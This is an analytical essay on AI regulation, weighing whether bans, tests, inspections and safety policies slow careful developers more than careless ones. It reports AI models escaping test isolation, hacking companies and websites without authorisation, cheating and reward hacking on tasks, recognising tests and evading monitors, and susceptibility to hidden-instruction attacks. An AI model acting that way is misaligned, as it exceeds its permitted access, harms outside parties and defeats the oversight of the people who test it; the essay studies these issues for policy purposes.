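Hibbard was right that wealthy organisations would build the most powerful AI. Anthropic's 2026 proposal exempts all but the developers with the highest revenue and spending, because they build the most capable systems. His claim that owners choose an AI's values has held up less well, because developers still can't reliably give a model the aims they want. Public control over the owners would not solve that technical problem.

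One problem with Hibbard's remedy is that he lists governments among the organisations with narrow aims. He relies on voters to keep them honest, which may work in a democracy, but he does not address governments that don't answer to voters. He therefore responds to Yudkowsky's trust in researchers but not to his point about rogue states.

### What lawmakers would enforce

Yudkowsky wrote that all of the many proposals he had heard for compulsory features in AI involved something supposedly "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought such rules appeal to people because they sound absolute, and that legislators who saw AI as an enemy to restrain would treat the best parts of his own design as loopholes. For example, his design let an AI modify itself, on the principle that if the AI no longer wants to be Friendly, its builders have already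 lost. He expected a committee to see this only as a missing safeguard.

He also objected that writing any theory into law, even his own, would slow improvements to it, because political influence would replace open argument. And he doubted that a court could check whether a developer had really obeyed such a law. So he preferred informal pressure from people who understood the subject and could judge each project freely.

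So far, lawmakers have mostly avoided writing theories of safety into law. Neither the state disclosure bills that Anthropic backed nor the mandatory testing it now wants would specify how to design an AI, so neither can require a wrong design.

A milder version of Yudkowsky's worry still applies to tests. Any test is based on an idea of what danger looks like, and Amodei fears that a powerful model might evade the tests, which would mean this idea was wrong. But a careful developer that passes a useless test loses only some time, whereas the law Yudkowsky feared would have forced the developer to build a worse AI.

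### Who keeps going after a ban

Yudkowsky thought that if governments outlawed AI research, or academics came to regard it as irresponsible, the most advanced project at any given time would be far more likely to belong to a group that cared less about Friendliness. He argued that a ban would also stop researchers from openly sharing ideas about safety and drive every project out of public view. In his view, a ban makes sense only if delaying the technology by a few years is worth having a noncompliant state or faction develop it first.

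Yudkowsky did not believe that a complete ban was possible. Joy kept writing that "we" must relinquish these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity is not unified in that way. He wanted people to get rid of nuclear weapons as a test case before claiming they could turn the whole planet away from computing.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, cited *Creating Friendly AI* for its definition of Friendly AI and reached much the same conclusion. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) wrote that regulating AI research would empower "the worst nations on earth", because computing power had become central to military strength. He argued that states would not give up such an advantage, and that even within one country it would be very hard to stop individuals from doing research. He wanted the United States to fund civilian work on Friendly AI instead. He thought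 a Friendly AI might help prevent less friendly ones and could warn people about the dangers of other new technologies.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt (2012) considered when governments might ban the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They imagined an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AI is near. Until then, governments would see no reason to act. They also would not know what to ban, because no clear line separated early work on general intelligence from the search engines and trading systems of the time, which were valuable and mostly harmless. A workshop of a dozen experts had tried to devise tests for that line and reached no firm conclusion. After a Sputnik moment, some nations would continue development for the benefits, and the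 technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate.

Goertzel and Pitt thought a failed ban could be much riskier than no ban, because it would slow AI somewhat while moving the work from cooperating countries to rogue ones. They expected cheating to be harder to detect than with nuclear weapons, whose tests have physical effects that other countries can observe from far away.

Bans are the extreme case, but ordinary regulation might have a similar effect. Mohit Kaushal and Scott Nolan (2015), in the Brookings Institution commentary *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the cost of compliance would slow teams that obeyed the law while others easily avoided it. They thought regulation works best where officials can identify the people they regulate and understand their work, but AI developers looked like any other technology company and seemed to need only "computers,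 electricity, engineers and caffeine". Kaushal and Nolan guessed that dozens of concealed projects already existed. They called the result "a very bad trade" if the first AI to pass human abilities ends up dominating. Theirs is the most cautious version of the argument, because they said only that regulation "might" have this effect and made their conclusion depend on that "if".

No country has banned frontier AI, so nobody has observed what happens after a ban. The closest case is the voluntary slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The rivals that gained ground during it were other well-funded companies, and no fringe group came near the lead.

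The fear of fringe groups and secret projects is less convincing now because training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, which is hard to hide. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* reports that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large one in the United Arab Emirates. Goertzel and Pitt called monitoring "next to impossible", but it currently looks easier than they expected, at least for the largest projects.

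Goertzel and Pitt predicted that rival nations would press ahead with AI after a Sputnik moment, which describes quite accurately how the US and Chinese governments reacted in 2026.

### Computing power

The growth in computing power that Yudkowsky points to would greatly shorten the delay from a leaky ban. Suppose that careful projects together have a success rate of 0.09 a year and rogue projects 0.01, as in the simple race model, and that a ban stops all the careful projects and none of the rogue ones. The careful projects' chance of being first drops from 90% to zero, but the median time until someone succeeds rises from about 7 years to about 69. Many people might accept that trade. But if growing computing power doubles every project's success rate every two years, the ban raises the median only from about 3.5 years to about 9.3, so the world gives up its careful projects for a delay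 of less than six years.

Computing power has grown faster than Yudkowsky assumed. In March 2001 he put a single chip at around a billion operations per second, doubling "every couple of years or so". Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 990 trillion, roughly a millionfold increase, or twenty doublings in twenty-one years. This comparison exaggerates the gain somewhat, because the H100 is a specialised chip and the figure counts low-precision arithmetic.

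He also assumed that nobody could stop this growth. In 2001 he pictured AI coming within reach of noncompliant nations, then factions, then a lone hacker in a basement. Computing power has spread much less evenly. A lone hacker can buy a few good chips, but almost no private person can afford the tens of thousands that a frontier developer uses. Governments can also restrict who buys them, as the United States does with its export controls.

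The article in Persuasion warns that within a few years, as methods and chips improve, the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor, which could put it within reach of terrorists. It concludes that governments should act before then, so a premise once used against bans is now an argument for imposing one soon.

### Support without a majority

In 2001 Yudkowsky called selective support "globally viable", because it needs no threshold of political power and every additional supporter adds to the total. He developed this idea in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that sorts strategies by how much cooperation they need. A local strategy needs enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a specific task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group,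 such as a legislature or the world's governments, to act in a certain way. A unanimous strategy, which he considered unworkable, fails if even a small group refuses.

Speeding up a good technology usually takes only a local effort, he wrote, while slowing a dangerous one requires most people to cooperate and halting it tends to require everyone to. He argued that raising a hundred million dollars is difficult, but vastly easier than changing politics worldwide. He now summed up the danger of growing computing power as a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which every eighteen months "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point".

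The chapter was more favourable to regulation than *Creating Friendly AI* had been, but on its argument the value of regulation depended partly on how suddenly AI would become powerful. If a single bad AI could not cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of Friendly AIs could keep the bad ones in check, it would be enough for most AIs to be Friendly. Laws could help achieve that by requiring researchers to publish their safety strategies or by penalising those whose AIs caused damage. But Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump in AI abilities was more likely, and in that case somebody had to build a Friendly AI before anyone built a worse one.

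The escapes of July 2026 did little harm, so the condition that one bad AI cannot cause a global catastrophe still held then. Amodei's forecast about more capable swarms implies that it may not hold for much longer.

Selective support produced results without a political majority. AI safety is now an established research field, and frontier companies employ many people in it. But support for safe AI can also speed up AI in general, as Nielsen's point about alignment work implies, so a positive effect isn't guaranteed. McGinnis and the Brookings writers also gave up the strategy's main advantage when they asked for public money, since a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project needs a political majority too.

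### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky kept his old position for some years. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), he, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman and others wrote that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. The institute had therefore chosen to promote Friendly AI. By 2013 he suspected that slower economic growth would help, because work on Friendly AI is harder to divide among many people than other AI work.

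The reversal was public by March 2023. In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) said he had not signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

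He gave an estimate that contradicts the one from 2001, which put safety at less than a tenth of the effort. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to bring AI to its current level, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long, which is more than thirty years. If the new estimate is right, a careful project has no chance of finishing before rivals who skip the safety work, and its own AI would be deadly if the project did that work but made a mistake. The article also mentions some twenty years of trying to get people in the industry to take the danger seriously, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most capable researchers would handle it.

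In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. They put an illustrative treaty online with the book. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which Anthropic's proposed rules would begin to apply. A new international agency would review training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would need no approval. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that the agency monitors.

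This design avoids the problem of lawmakers enforcing a wrong theory, because inspectors need no theory of Friendliness to count chips and arithmetic operations. It also drops the premise that nobody can control the growth of computing power. The concern behind that premise remains, so the agency could lower the limits as methods improve, and the treaty would also restrict some research. Yudkowsky has also become less suspicious of power. In 2001 he wrote that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" rarely works as a social process. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, in the book's online supplement, says that the bar for state intervention should be high but that superintelligence easily clears it.

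Yudkowsky never dropped the premise that prohibited work moves to whoever refuses to stop. His TIME article calls for immediate multinational agreements to prevent this, and the draft treaty would deny AI chips to countries that don't join. His 2008 paper classified halting a technology as a unanimous strategy, which requires everyone to cooperate and is therefore almost hopeless. The treaty tries to turn it into a majoritarian strategy, which requires only most parties to cooperate, by relying on a coalition that controls the supply of chips and is ready to use force.

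The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is a mixed precedent. It has 191 parties and, according to the commentary on the draft, has kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built weapons anyway. The world has survived those four failures, whereas a single superintelligence would, according to Yudkowsky, kill everyone.

Yudkowsky answers that governments will want to comply. According to *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another part of the supplement, a country that understood the threat would have no reason to rush ahead, and even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. That example is weaker than it looks, because North Korea was willing to break international rules to build the weapons, and Yudkowsky fears the building of superintelligence itself. The argument also requires governments to share his view of the danger, and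 in 2026 neither the US nor the Chinese government did.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's excerpts from *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* disagreed about whether the proposal was sane. One granted that accepting a much higher risk of nuclear war makes sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, puts the chance of doom above 99%, but called the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone who puts it below 20%. Another pointed out that Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A third replied that neither target belonged to a nuclear power.

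Much of the difference between Yudkowsky's 2001 and 2025 views is about whether any project can succeed safely. In 2001 he thought some could, so a ban that stopped them but missed a rogue state would have removed the best chance of a good outcome. He now thinks none can, so he sees no loss of safety in stopping careful developers. His old objection to a ban that some projects evade still applies for people who think today's careful developers have a reasonable chance of succeeding safely.

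## Whether a rule can tell safe projects from unsafe ones

People who think some of today's developers might succeed safely will want a restriction to stop only the others, but officials can do that only if they can observe something that separates the two groups. They can mostly observe how careful a developer is, through how many people it assigns to safety, what it promises in public, and how its models score on tests. Whether its AI will cause a catastrophe depends on how a system that may not exist yet will behave in situations nobody has tried, which even the developer doesn't know. A developer can misjudge its model despite being careful, or avoid a catastrophe by luck despite being careless.

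A rule that rewards care improves safety only to the extent that care prevents catastrophes. Nobody has measured that extent, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from.

### What an inspector can check

Yudkowsky wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that he did not believe anyone could write a law that guaranteed a Friendly AI and that a court could also check objectively. He contrasted AI with nanotechnology, where the Foresight Guidelines recommend that a self-copying device carry its blueprint in encrypted form, so that any copying error scrambles it. An inspector can check a device for this. Yudkowsky thought that checking an AI for the design features he recommended would be harder but still possible. But he saw no way to verify that the programmers had avoided fooling themselves while teaching the AI its values, or that they had kept what he called "unity of will", roughly meaning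 that the AI and its makers share aims.

The encrypted blueprint is a feature that a system either has or lacks, but shared aims are a property of everything the system would do, including in situations that have not come up. Yudkowsky compared a law on Friendliness to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is code divided into parts that engineers can change separately. A programmer who doesn't understand modularity will obey by writing code that only looks modular.

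Yudkowsky imagined engineers designing an AI piece by piece, so an inspector could at least look for the pieces. Developers now train their models, which makes inspection harder because nobody can read the resulting numbers as if they were a design. It is easier in that inspectors can now watch a real model work on thousands of tasks, which nobody could do in 2001.

Yudkowsky's claim is probably still true, but he was asking for a guarantee. A rule can be useful without one if it stops unsafe projects more often than safe ones. Suppose a government lets a project continue only if it passes some check, which safe projects pass with probability p and unsafe ones with probability q. The rule then stops a share 1 − p of the safe work and 1 − q of the unsafe work, so its differential effect is p − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the effect is 30 percentage points in favour of safe projects, and the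 odds that a safe project finishes first rise by half.

Passing the same check is weak evidence that any single project is safe. If 20 projects in 100 are safe, 18 safe ones and 48 unsafe ones pass, so almost three quarters of the approved projects are unsafe. The check may be good enough when people can repair the damage afterwards, but it is a poor basis for approving projects when one failure is fatal.

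### Reputation and the incidents of 2026

A developer's reputation is the easiest sign to use, but it can mislead. Anthropic has the strongest reputation for caution, yet there were break-ins at three companies during its own tests in July. The September 2026 commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model also tried to hack real systems, without authorisation, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic then paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

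The Hugging Face break-in was one of at least two such incidents involving OpenAI. Prothom Alo cites a Reuters report that a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, while company officials kept the matter quiet.

These incidents are only weak evidence about whether careful developers do better than careless ones, because an incident enters the record only if somebody notices and discloses it. A company that runs demanding hacking tests will see more break-ins than one that runs none. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the public and to the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which adds that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. If a rule counted disclosed incidents against a developer, the obvious response would be not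 to disclose the next one, as with the German website.

Some people also doubt that the reputations are deserved. Charlie Bullock, the same institute's senior policy director, wrote on X that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", according to the news site Common Dreams. He noted that the only federal bill the company had promoted would have let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. A company's lobbying may be weak evidence about its engineering, but it is relevant to whether the company would accept an order to stop.

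### Published safety policies

A regulator could instead look at a developer's written commitments. Anthropic has two such documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to satisfy SB 53, California's disclosure law. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. He does not know how lawmakers could specify a risk report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to game if they chose to. He still values the voluntary reports because they have often revealed things that embarrassed the companies that wrote them.

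A company has reason to promise less in a document that a state can enforce, since it might break any extra promise it makes. Requiring a policy by law can therefore make the policy less informative. The requirement may still catch a developer that has no safety plan at all, which would be a modest gain.

A policy also describes what a developer intends. OpenAI meant to run its July test in isolation from the internet, but the models escaped that isolation.

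### Outside inspection

Outsiders with access to a company's records can check whether it does what it has promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish all the evidence, because some would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to see it and report their conclusions. It says evaluators need to know how evaluations go wrong and must not hold equity in the company they examine.

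OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on November 16, 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, studies scheming, which means that a model covertly works against its developers. Mowshowitz describes the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
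- Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claim about training comes closest to something an inspector can look up, because Apollo will see training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. For the other three claims, Apollo has to show that something is absent. Finding no subversion is reassuring only to the extent that Apollo's staff would have found it if it existed, which is why the claim about detectable reasoning matters so much. Even if all four claims hold for today's models, they could fail for the next one.

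The terms limit what outsiders will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

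Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such inspections "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that others have asked whether the science is mature enough and the evaluators independent enough. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

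Even so, inspection gives a regulator better information than reputation or a published policy, because inspectors can find out things the developer would rather not announce. It is also fairly close to the informal judgement that Yudkowsky preferred to formal rules, since he warned that a list of features and test scores "can't be the sole tool". But a regulator who relies on such judgements gives up some of the objectivity that a court would want. At present, a developer's willingness to let inspectors in is also a sign of care, since a company with something to hide has more to lose, but it stops being a sign once a law requires every developer to let them in.

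### Test results

Unlike the other signs, test results describe the models themselves. The US standards agency NIST explains that researchers have long known that AI systems exploit loopholes in the tasks people give them, which is called reward hacking. A model rewarded in training for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work, for instance by finding a hidden answer key.

The AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, in December 2026. For one benchmark, the company gave agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, counted the share of runs in which an agent cheated, and averaged the shares. It tested 20 models. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

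| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. The difference in generation may explain part of the gap, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen also cheated more than twice as often as Neon, and Gray Swan published its reports on Hydrogen and Neon within a week of each other. A rule that licensed Google as a company would treat all three models alike.

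The company's name did predict the result quite well for OpenAI and Anthropic, though, since their models took the top seven places. The name was less useful in 2025, when the two companies tested each other's models, because some of OpenAI's models did better than Anthropic's and others did worse. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

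The ranking of models also depends on the test. Gray Swan measured how often attackers could take over an agent by hiding instructions in the material it was reading. Google did best, with attackers succeeding against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A regulator who wanted one ranking of developers would have to decide how much a model's cheating matters compared with its vulnerability to these attacks.

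Two tests of cheating also give different levels. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, put Claude Opus 5.5 at 11%, Gemini at 75% and Grok at 78%. Opus had the lowest rate of the models listed in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gray Swan's test put Opus at 4.1%. The two tests roughly agree about which models cheat a lot, but under a legal limit of, say, 5%, Opus would pass on Gray Swan's test and fail on CheatBench.

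Even a low rate of cheating can add up over many opportunities. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's view that "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%", because agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheated at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% and each opportunity were independent, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance would be 98%.

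### What the tests leave out

Gray Swan measures how often a model cheats, not how much damage it could do. A weak model that cheats on half its tasks may only waste people's time, while a very capable one that cheats on one in a thousand may break into another company. Gray Swan regards cheating on low-stakes tasks as a sign of larger problems where the stakes are higher, which is plausible, but the benchmark does not test it.

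The tracker also covers released models. One of the models that escaped at OpenAI in July was an unreleased research prototype. A rule meant to prevent such escapes would need tests of models that only the developer has.

Models may behave worse under pressure than in a calm test. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, a set of 5,874 tasks in which an agent's safe method keeps failing and a harmful shortcut would work. On average, models took the harmful option 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% with it. OpenAI's o3 looked the safest at first, at 2.2%, but its rate rose to 10.5% under the greatest pressure. The rate reached 40.3% when the researchers also gave the harmful tool an innocent name, even though they told the models what the tool did. Developers have replaced these models since, so the results are weak evidence about current ones,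 but they show that a test designer's choice of words can make the same model look safe or dangerous.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking. A score from such a run shows how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

### Whether developers would game the tests

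Developers already like to do well on public tests, and they would care far more if a licence depended on the result. Suppose a law barred any model that cheated in more than 5% of runs. A developer whose model failed could find and remove the training rewards that had taught it to cheat, which might take months. Or it could train the model on tasks that resemble the test until the score fell. An even easier shortcut would be to add an instruction not to cheat during the test and remove it afterwards. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions as simple as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

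PropensityBench suggests that the quick method might produce models that avoid suspicious words more than harmful acts. The models it tested avoided tools with alarming names, but many misused the same tools under harmless names. This resembles code that only looks modular. Training can make matters worse. Mazeika says that models may learn to evade their monitors because evasion is the most efficient way to get the reward.

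Gaming the check mostly raises q, the share of unsafe projects that pass. Once q reaches p, the share of safe projects that pass, the check no longer favours safe projects. If careful developers spend months fixing a problem while careless ones spend a week hiding its symptoms, the rule slows the careful ones more.

Regulators could make the tests harder to game. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and a regulator could also replace them often and vary the pressure they put on the model. Combining tests with inspection would work much better than either alone, because inspectors who can read the training data can see whether a developer has been teaching its model to pass.

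### If no present project is safe

Some people think sorting developers is pointless because no current project is safe. Yudkowsky believes this, and Krueger comes close. In Henri Mattila's interview *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger says that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments worldwide change course. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have written a similar conclusion into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, whoever builds it, and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation.

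If they are right, a restriction cannot slow safe projects more than unsafe ones, because there are no safe projects. The share of safe projects in the formula above is then zero, so every project that passes a check is unsafe, however good the check is. Exempting careful developers from the restriction would let them cause the catastrophe instead.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, reach similar advice by a different argument. They say that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, some projects may still be safe, but nobody can tell which ones, though better tests might change that.

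Amodei argues that the chance of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back, so the risk is not fixed. On this view, "safe" and "unsafe" are the ends of a scale, and it matters how safe the first very capable AI is.

The arithmetic supports this up to a point. In the even race from earlier, suppose a careful developer's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one's has a 50% chance. Neither is safe, and the overall risk is 35%. A rule that cuts the careful developers' chance of being first from 50% to 43.75% raises the risk to about 36.9%. If the two probabilities are instead 90% and 95%, as a pessimist might say, the same rule raises the risk only from 92.5% to 92.8%. The harm from a bad differential effect is the careful developers' lost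 chance of being first multiplied by the gap between the two probabilities. The rule also delays the first success by 1.25 years. If safety researchers used that time to lower both probabilities by two percentage points, the delay would just about cancel the harm in the first case and easily outweigh it in the second.

The argument for sparing careful developers therefore requires a large gap between them and the others, even if no developer is safe. The evidence for a large gap is thin. Grok 4.7 cheated more than sixty times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but nobody knows how this ratio relates to the risk of catastrophe. Even Amodei, who wrote that Anthropic had tried to put caution before speed, concluded in September 2026 that this was not enough.

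Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build much more powerful AI safely. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't. To keep that promise, the company would have to recognise that its own project was unsafe, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how it would.

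## How a restriction can slow careful developers more

A restriction can favour careless developers even if officials misjudge nobody, because it reaches some developers more easily than others. Companies that publish their plans, answer inspectors honestly and keep their promises are easy to reach, and many of them are careful, so the restriction can slow careful developers more.

The compliance share is the fraction of a kind of work that a restriction affects in practice. Suppose a rule slows the work it affects by 25%, and it affects 80% of careful developers' work and 40% of careless developers' work. Careful work then slows by 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and careless work by 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%. In the simple race from earlier, even odds become 0.8 to 0.9, so the chance that a careful project finishes first falls from 50% to 47%.

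With the same compliance shares, a stricter rule hurts the careful projects' position more, although it also buys more time:

| Slowdown of covered work | Careful work slows by | Careless work slows by | Chance a careful project is first | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50% | 5 years |
| 25% | 20% | 10% | 47% | 5.9 years |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 43% | 7.1 years |
| 100% (a ban) | 80% | 40% | 25% | 12.5 years |

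If regulators could raise the careless developers' compliance share to 80%, careful projects would keep their 50% chance of finishing first no matter how strict the rule was. Anyone worried about who finishes first therefore has more reason to care about enforcement than about strictness.

### Volunteers and evaders

A voluntary rule has a compliance share of zero among developers who don't volunteer. If the rule above were a pledge that covered 80% of careful work and no careless work, the careful projects' chance would fall to 44%. This gives companies a good reason to want to slow down together. In September 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the competitors might find it hard to agree.

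A law also covers developers who would never volunteer to follow its rules, but only where inspectors can detect violations. Inspectors can spot a large data centre from space, but they can't easily tell whether a company used its newest model to build the next one, or what happened in a test that went wrong. Anthropic found Claude's three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. If a law had required developers to stop work for a month after any such discovery, Anthropic would have stopped because it had checked its own test runs, while Google might never have stopped without the newspaper's inquiry.

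A rule can also discourage honesty. Anthropic's old safety policy required costly safeguards, or even a pause, once the company declared that a model had reached a certain level of ability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, that this gave the company a reason not to declare the level. A law with the same trigger would slow a developer that reported its models' abilities truthfully, but not one that played them down.

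### Leakage

Leakage is the part of a slowdown that is lost when work moves to people or places the restriction does not bind. The term comes from climate policy, where a carbon price in one country can push factories into another. Economists measure it as the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 25 studies, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found that most estimates lay between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%, when countries did not also tax carbon at the border. At the mean, cutting 100 tonnes at home adds 14 tonnes elsewhere, for a net cut of 86. These figures come mostly from simulations, so they are only a rough guide even for carbon.

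A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but the effect of displaced AI work depends on who picks it up. If 14% of the work lost in the 25% example moves to careless developers and is just as productive there, the careful projects' chance falls to 46% instead of 47%. If more than a third of the lost work moves to careless developers, they end up faster than they were before the rule. A leakage rate that climate economists would consider bad but tolerable could therefore make an AI rule counterproductive for anyone who cares mainly about which developers finish first. Leakage to careful developers in other places would help.

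Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, but AI customers can move faster than factories. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within weeks it accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. Although no restriction caused this shift, it suggests how quickly a company that held a model back might lose revenue.

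Some investors were less worried, because large companies take a long time to replace a supplier. The data centres used to train frontier models also can't be moved quickly. So a short restriction would probably drive customers away before much of the research left, while a long one could drive away both. How much business and research moves to another country, especially China, also depends on export controls.

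### Safety research, fixed costs and misdirected effort

Safety researchers study AI models, so a rule that delays a careful developer's next model also delays research on that model. Amodei compares studying alignment on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

How much a delay would set back safety research today depends on whether researchers still have enough to learn from existing models. Amodei thinks they do, and calls these models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a delay of some months would do safety research little harm and would give researchers more time to study the models they have. A pause of many years would set the research back more, because some dangers may appear only in stronger models.

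A rule's effect also depends on which work it covers and who checks compliance. OpenAI's pause in September covered evaluation as well as training, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, and evaluation is how developers find dangerous behaviour. But OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test in July, so stopping tests was not obviously a mistake. Anthropic's rule for itself is narrower. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but alignment, security and other safety work may continue. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between the two kinds of work and that nobody outside the company checks whether it keeps to the 14 days. If every developer had to follow such a rule without outside checks, a careless one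 could label most of its research as safety work.

Some compliance costs are roughly the same for every developer, so they take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. If audits and inspectors cost $20 million a year, a company with a research budget of $2 billion would spend 1% of it on compliance, and a company with $100 million would spend 20%. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about the law that Amodei wants, which would require government testing, an embedded evaluator, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new frontier model to build its successor. Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion, can afford all this much more easily than a laboratory still trying to reach the frontier.

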